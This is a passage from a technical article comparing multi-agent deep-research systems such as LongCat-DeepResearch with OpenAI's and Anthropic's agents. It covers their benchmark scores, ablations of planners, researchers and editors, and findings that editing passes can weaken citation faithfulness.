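LongCat-DeepResearch scored 55.25 on DeepResearch Bench, slightly above OpenAI's agent at 54.95 and Anthropic's at 53.43. GPT-5.5 was the judge, so these scores can't be compared with VeriTrace's. On DeepResearch Bench II, LongCat-DeepResearch led on recall of expected information, with 46.42% against 44.37% for Anthropic's agent. It led by more on analysis, with 60.69% against 52.26% for OpenAI's agent.

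The weak point of Meituan's system was presentation. It scored 49.96 for readability on DeepResearch Bench, below OpenAI's agent (51.51) and Anthropic's (51.35). On Meituan's own benchmark, it scored 52.99 for presentation, compared with 74.64 for OpenAI's agent. The Meituan team acknowledges that the reports can be long, dense or repetitive. Critics of parallel writing would predict these problems, even when every researcher can read the plan and editors see the entire draft. The team did not run FACT, so there is no comparable figure for citation accuracy.

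The ablations test some of these choices on subsets of two benchmarks. ResearchRubrics scores reports against criteria written by experts.

| Version | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 48.68 | 79.14 |
| One planner, without the judge and critic | 44.65 | 74.46 |
| One researcher for the whole report | 45.64 | 78.49 |
| No editors | 48.60 | 78.00 |

The version with one researcher comes close to what Yan recommended in 2025. A single agent received the same plan, did all the research in one continuous history and wrote the whole draft. It scored about 3 points lower than the version with separate researchers on DeepResearch Bench II and 0.65 lower on ResearchRubrics. The single researcher could use as many searches as the separate researchers combined, up to a fixed limit, but the two versions did different amounts of work. The team graded each report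 once and gives no margin of error for this comparison, so the small difference on ResearchRubrics may be chance.

The complete system also outscored a single agent on the full benchmarks. With an older LongCat model, a single agent that researched and then wrote its report directly scored 33.13 on DeepResearch Bench II and 47.65 on DeepResearch Bench, while the complete system scored 48.68 and 53.58. The complete system also added planners, editors and more computation, so separate researchers may not account for the whole gain. Still, a system designed to give agents more context did better when it divided the research and writing by section.

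The planning results don't show whether planners need source text. On another subset of ResearchRubrics, merging three plans instead of using one raised the share of criteria that the plan covered from 53.76% to 60.47%, and the finished report's score from 81.67 to 85.13. A round of criticism and revision improved the plan's coverage again but not the report's score. All of these planners had read sources, so the gains come from having several planners and combining their work.

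Planners that read sources can still produce poor plans. For a review of research on generative AI and jobs, the planners chose 14 subsections but left out studies that the benchmark required, including one that compared doctors' answers to patients with a chatbot's. The researchers followed the plan, and the report contained none of the expected information. It scored 11.43 out of 100 despite being more than 121,000 characters long. LongCat's plan is fixed once the researchers start work, so a researcher that notices a gap elsewhere in the report can't change the plan.

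### Restricted writers followed by an editor with a full view

An editor could repair the faults that separate writers leave behind while the writers keep their short inputs. LongCat's records show how this works. In a report on managing investments, two researchers both described a 1992 study by the economists Fama and French, which found that a share's sensitivity to the market did not explain its average return. The finding was relevant to both sections. The global editor assigned the full account to one section and had the other shortened to a brief mention with a cross-reference. (The cross-reference pointed to "S1.5", a label that the heading in the finished report no longer showed.)

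Editing also resolved a contradiction in another report. A table described a study of online learning as covering 3,348 people in the "Arab Region", while the detailed discussion described 280 students and 50 teaching staff in Jordan. The edited table agreed with the discussion. An editor can find such a conflict by comparing two parts of a draft, but needs the source to know which version is right.

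On average, the editors helped only slightly. Removing them lowered the score by 0.08 points on DeepResearch Bench II and 1.14 on ResearchRubrics. In a separate experiment, a judge found reports no more readable after one ordinary round of editing. The researchers then tried three rounds with an improved editor that also received excerpts from the sources. On a readability scale where scores above 50 favor the edited reports, the judge gave them 62.5 on ResearchRubrics but 45.4 on DeepResearch Bench II.

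Editing can also damage citations. In a LongCat report on universal basic income, the editors made the sections on individual trials clearer but weakened the attribution of the figures, and the report's score fell by 1.25 points. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* found much larger losses when it asked five research agents to revise their own reports. The agents made more than 90% of the requested changes but damaged 16% to 28% of the points covered in the earlier draft.

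Some of the requests concerned only format, such as adding bullet points or a short summary. These most resemble the work of an editor that smooths an assembled draft, and they should leave the content unchanged. Yet coverage fell for all five agents on all three sets of questions, by 1.0 to 16.2 points.

The researchers then gave the revision to a separate editing agent, which they chose for its ability to follow instructions and equipped with web search. They tested it with OpenAI's agent and with DR Tulu, an open research agent, on 75 questions. Each request asked for one missing point to be added or one incorrect point to be corrected. In the table, citation faithfulness is the share of cited claims that their sources support. Damaged points are those that the report covered less well after the revision.

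| Who revised the report | Change in coverage | Change in citation faithfulness | Damaged points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent | −3.7 | −22.2 | 29.6% |
| Separate editor, OpenAI's report | +5.1 | −30.4 | 10.7% |
| DR Tulu | +0.6 | −4.1 | 25.6% |
| Separate editor, DR Tulu's report | +5.8 | −8.4 | 9.5% |

The separate editor preserved much more of the content but damaged the citations more. In OpenAI's case, faithfulness fell from 74.6% to about 44%. A designer who looked only at coverage would conclude that the editor had improved the reports.

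The causes are still unclear. The agents in this study ran on older or smaller models, such as OpenAI's o4-mini, and current models may edit more carefully. The editor also answered requests for new content, which wouldn't be necessary if its only job were to remove repetition. Rewriting one section at a time, as LongCat's local editors do, may limit the damage. But LongCat's ablations measure overall report quality, and a report could keep its score while losing some of its supporting citations.

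A restricted pipeline could avoid some of these losses by separating the decision to edit from the rewriting. The editor would read the full draft and list the repetitions, contradictions and missed connections. Each problem would then go back to the writer of the affected section, which still has the bound quotes. For the Aldby route, software would also have to give the writer on winter reliability the record from the chapter on running costs, and add the record's number to the permitted citations. Software could then compare the citations before and after the edit and flag any that had disappeared. It would miss a citation that stayed in place while the sentence changed its meaning, so a checker would still have to compare the edited sentences with their quotes.

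Another way to keep edits from removing citations is to add them last. In Anthropic's system, a citation agent adds the references after the lead agent has finished the text. However, Worledge and colleagues found that citations added after writing tend to fail more often. Anthropic hasn't published a citation accuracy figure for its citation agent.
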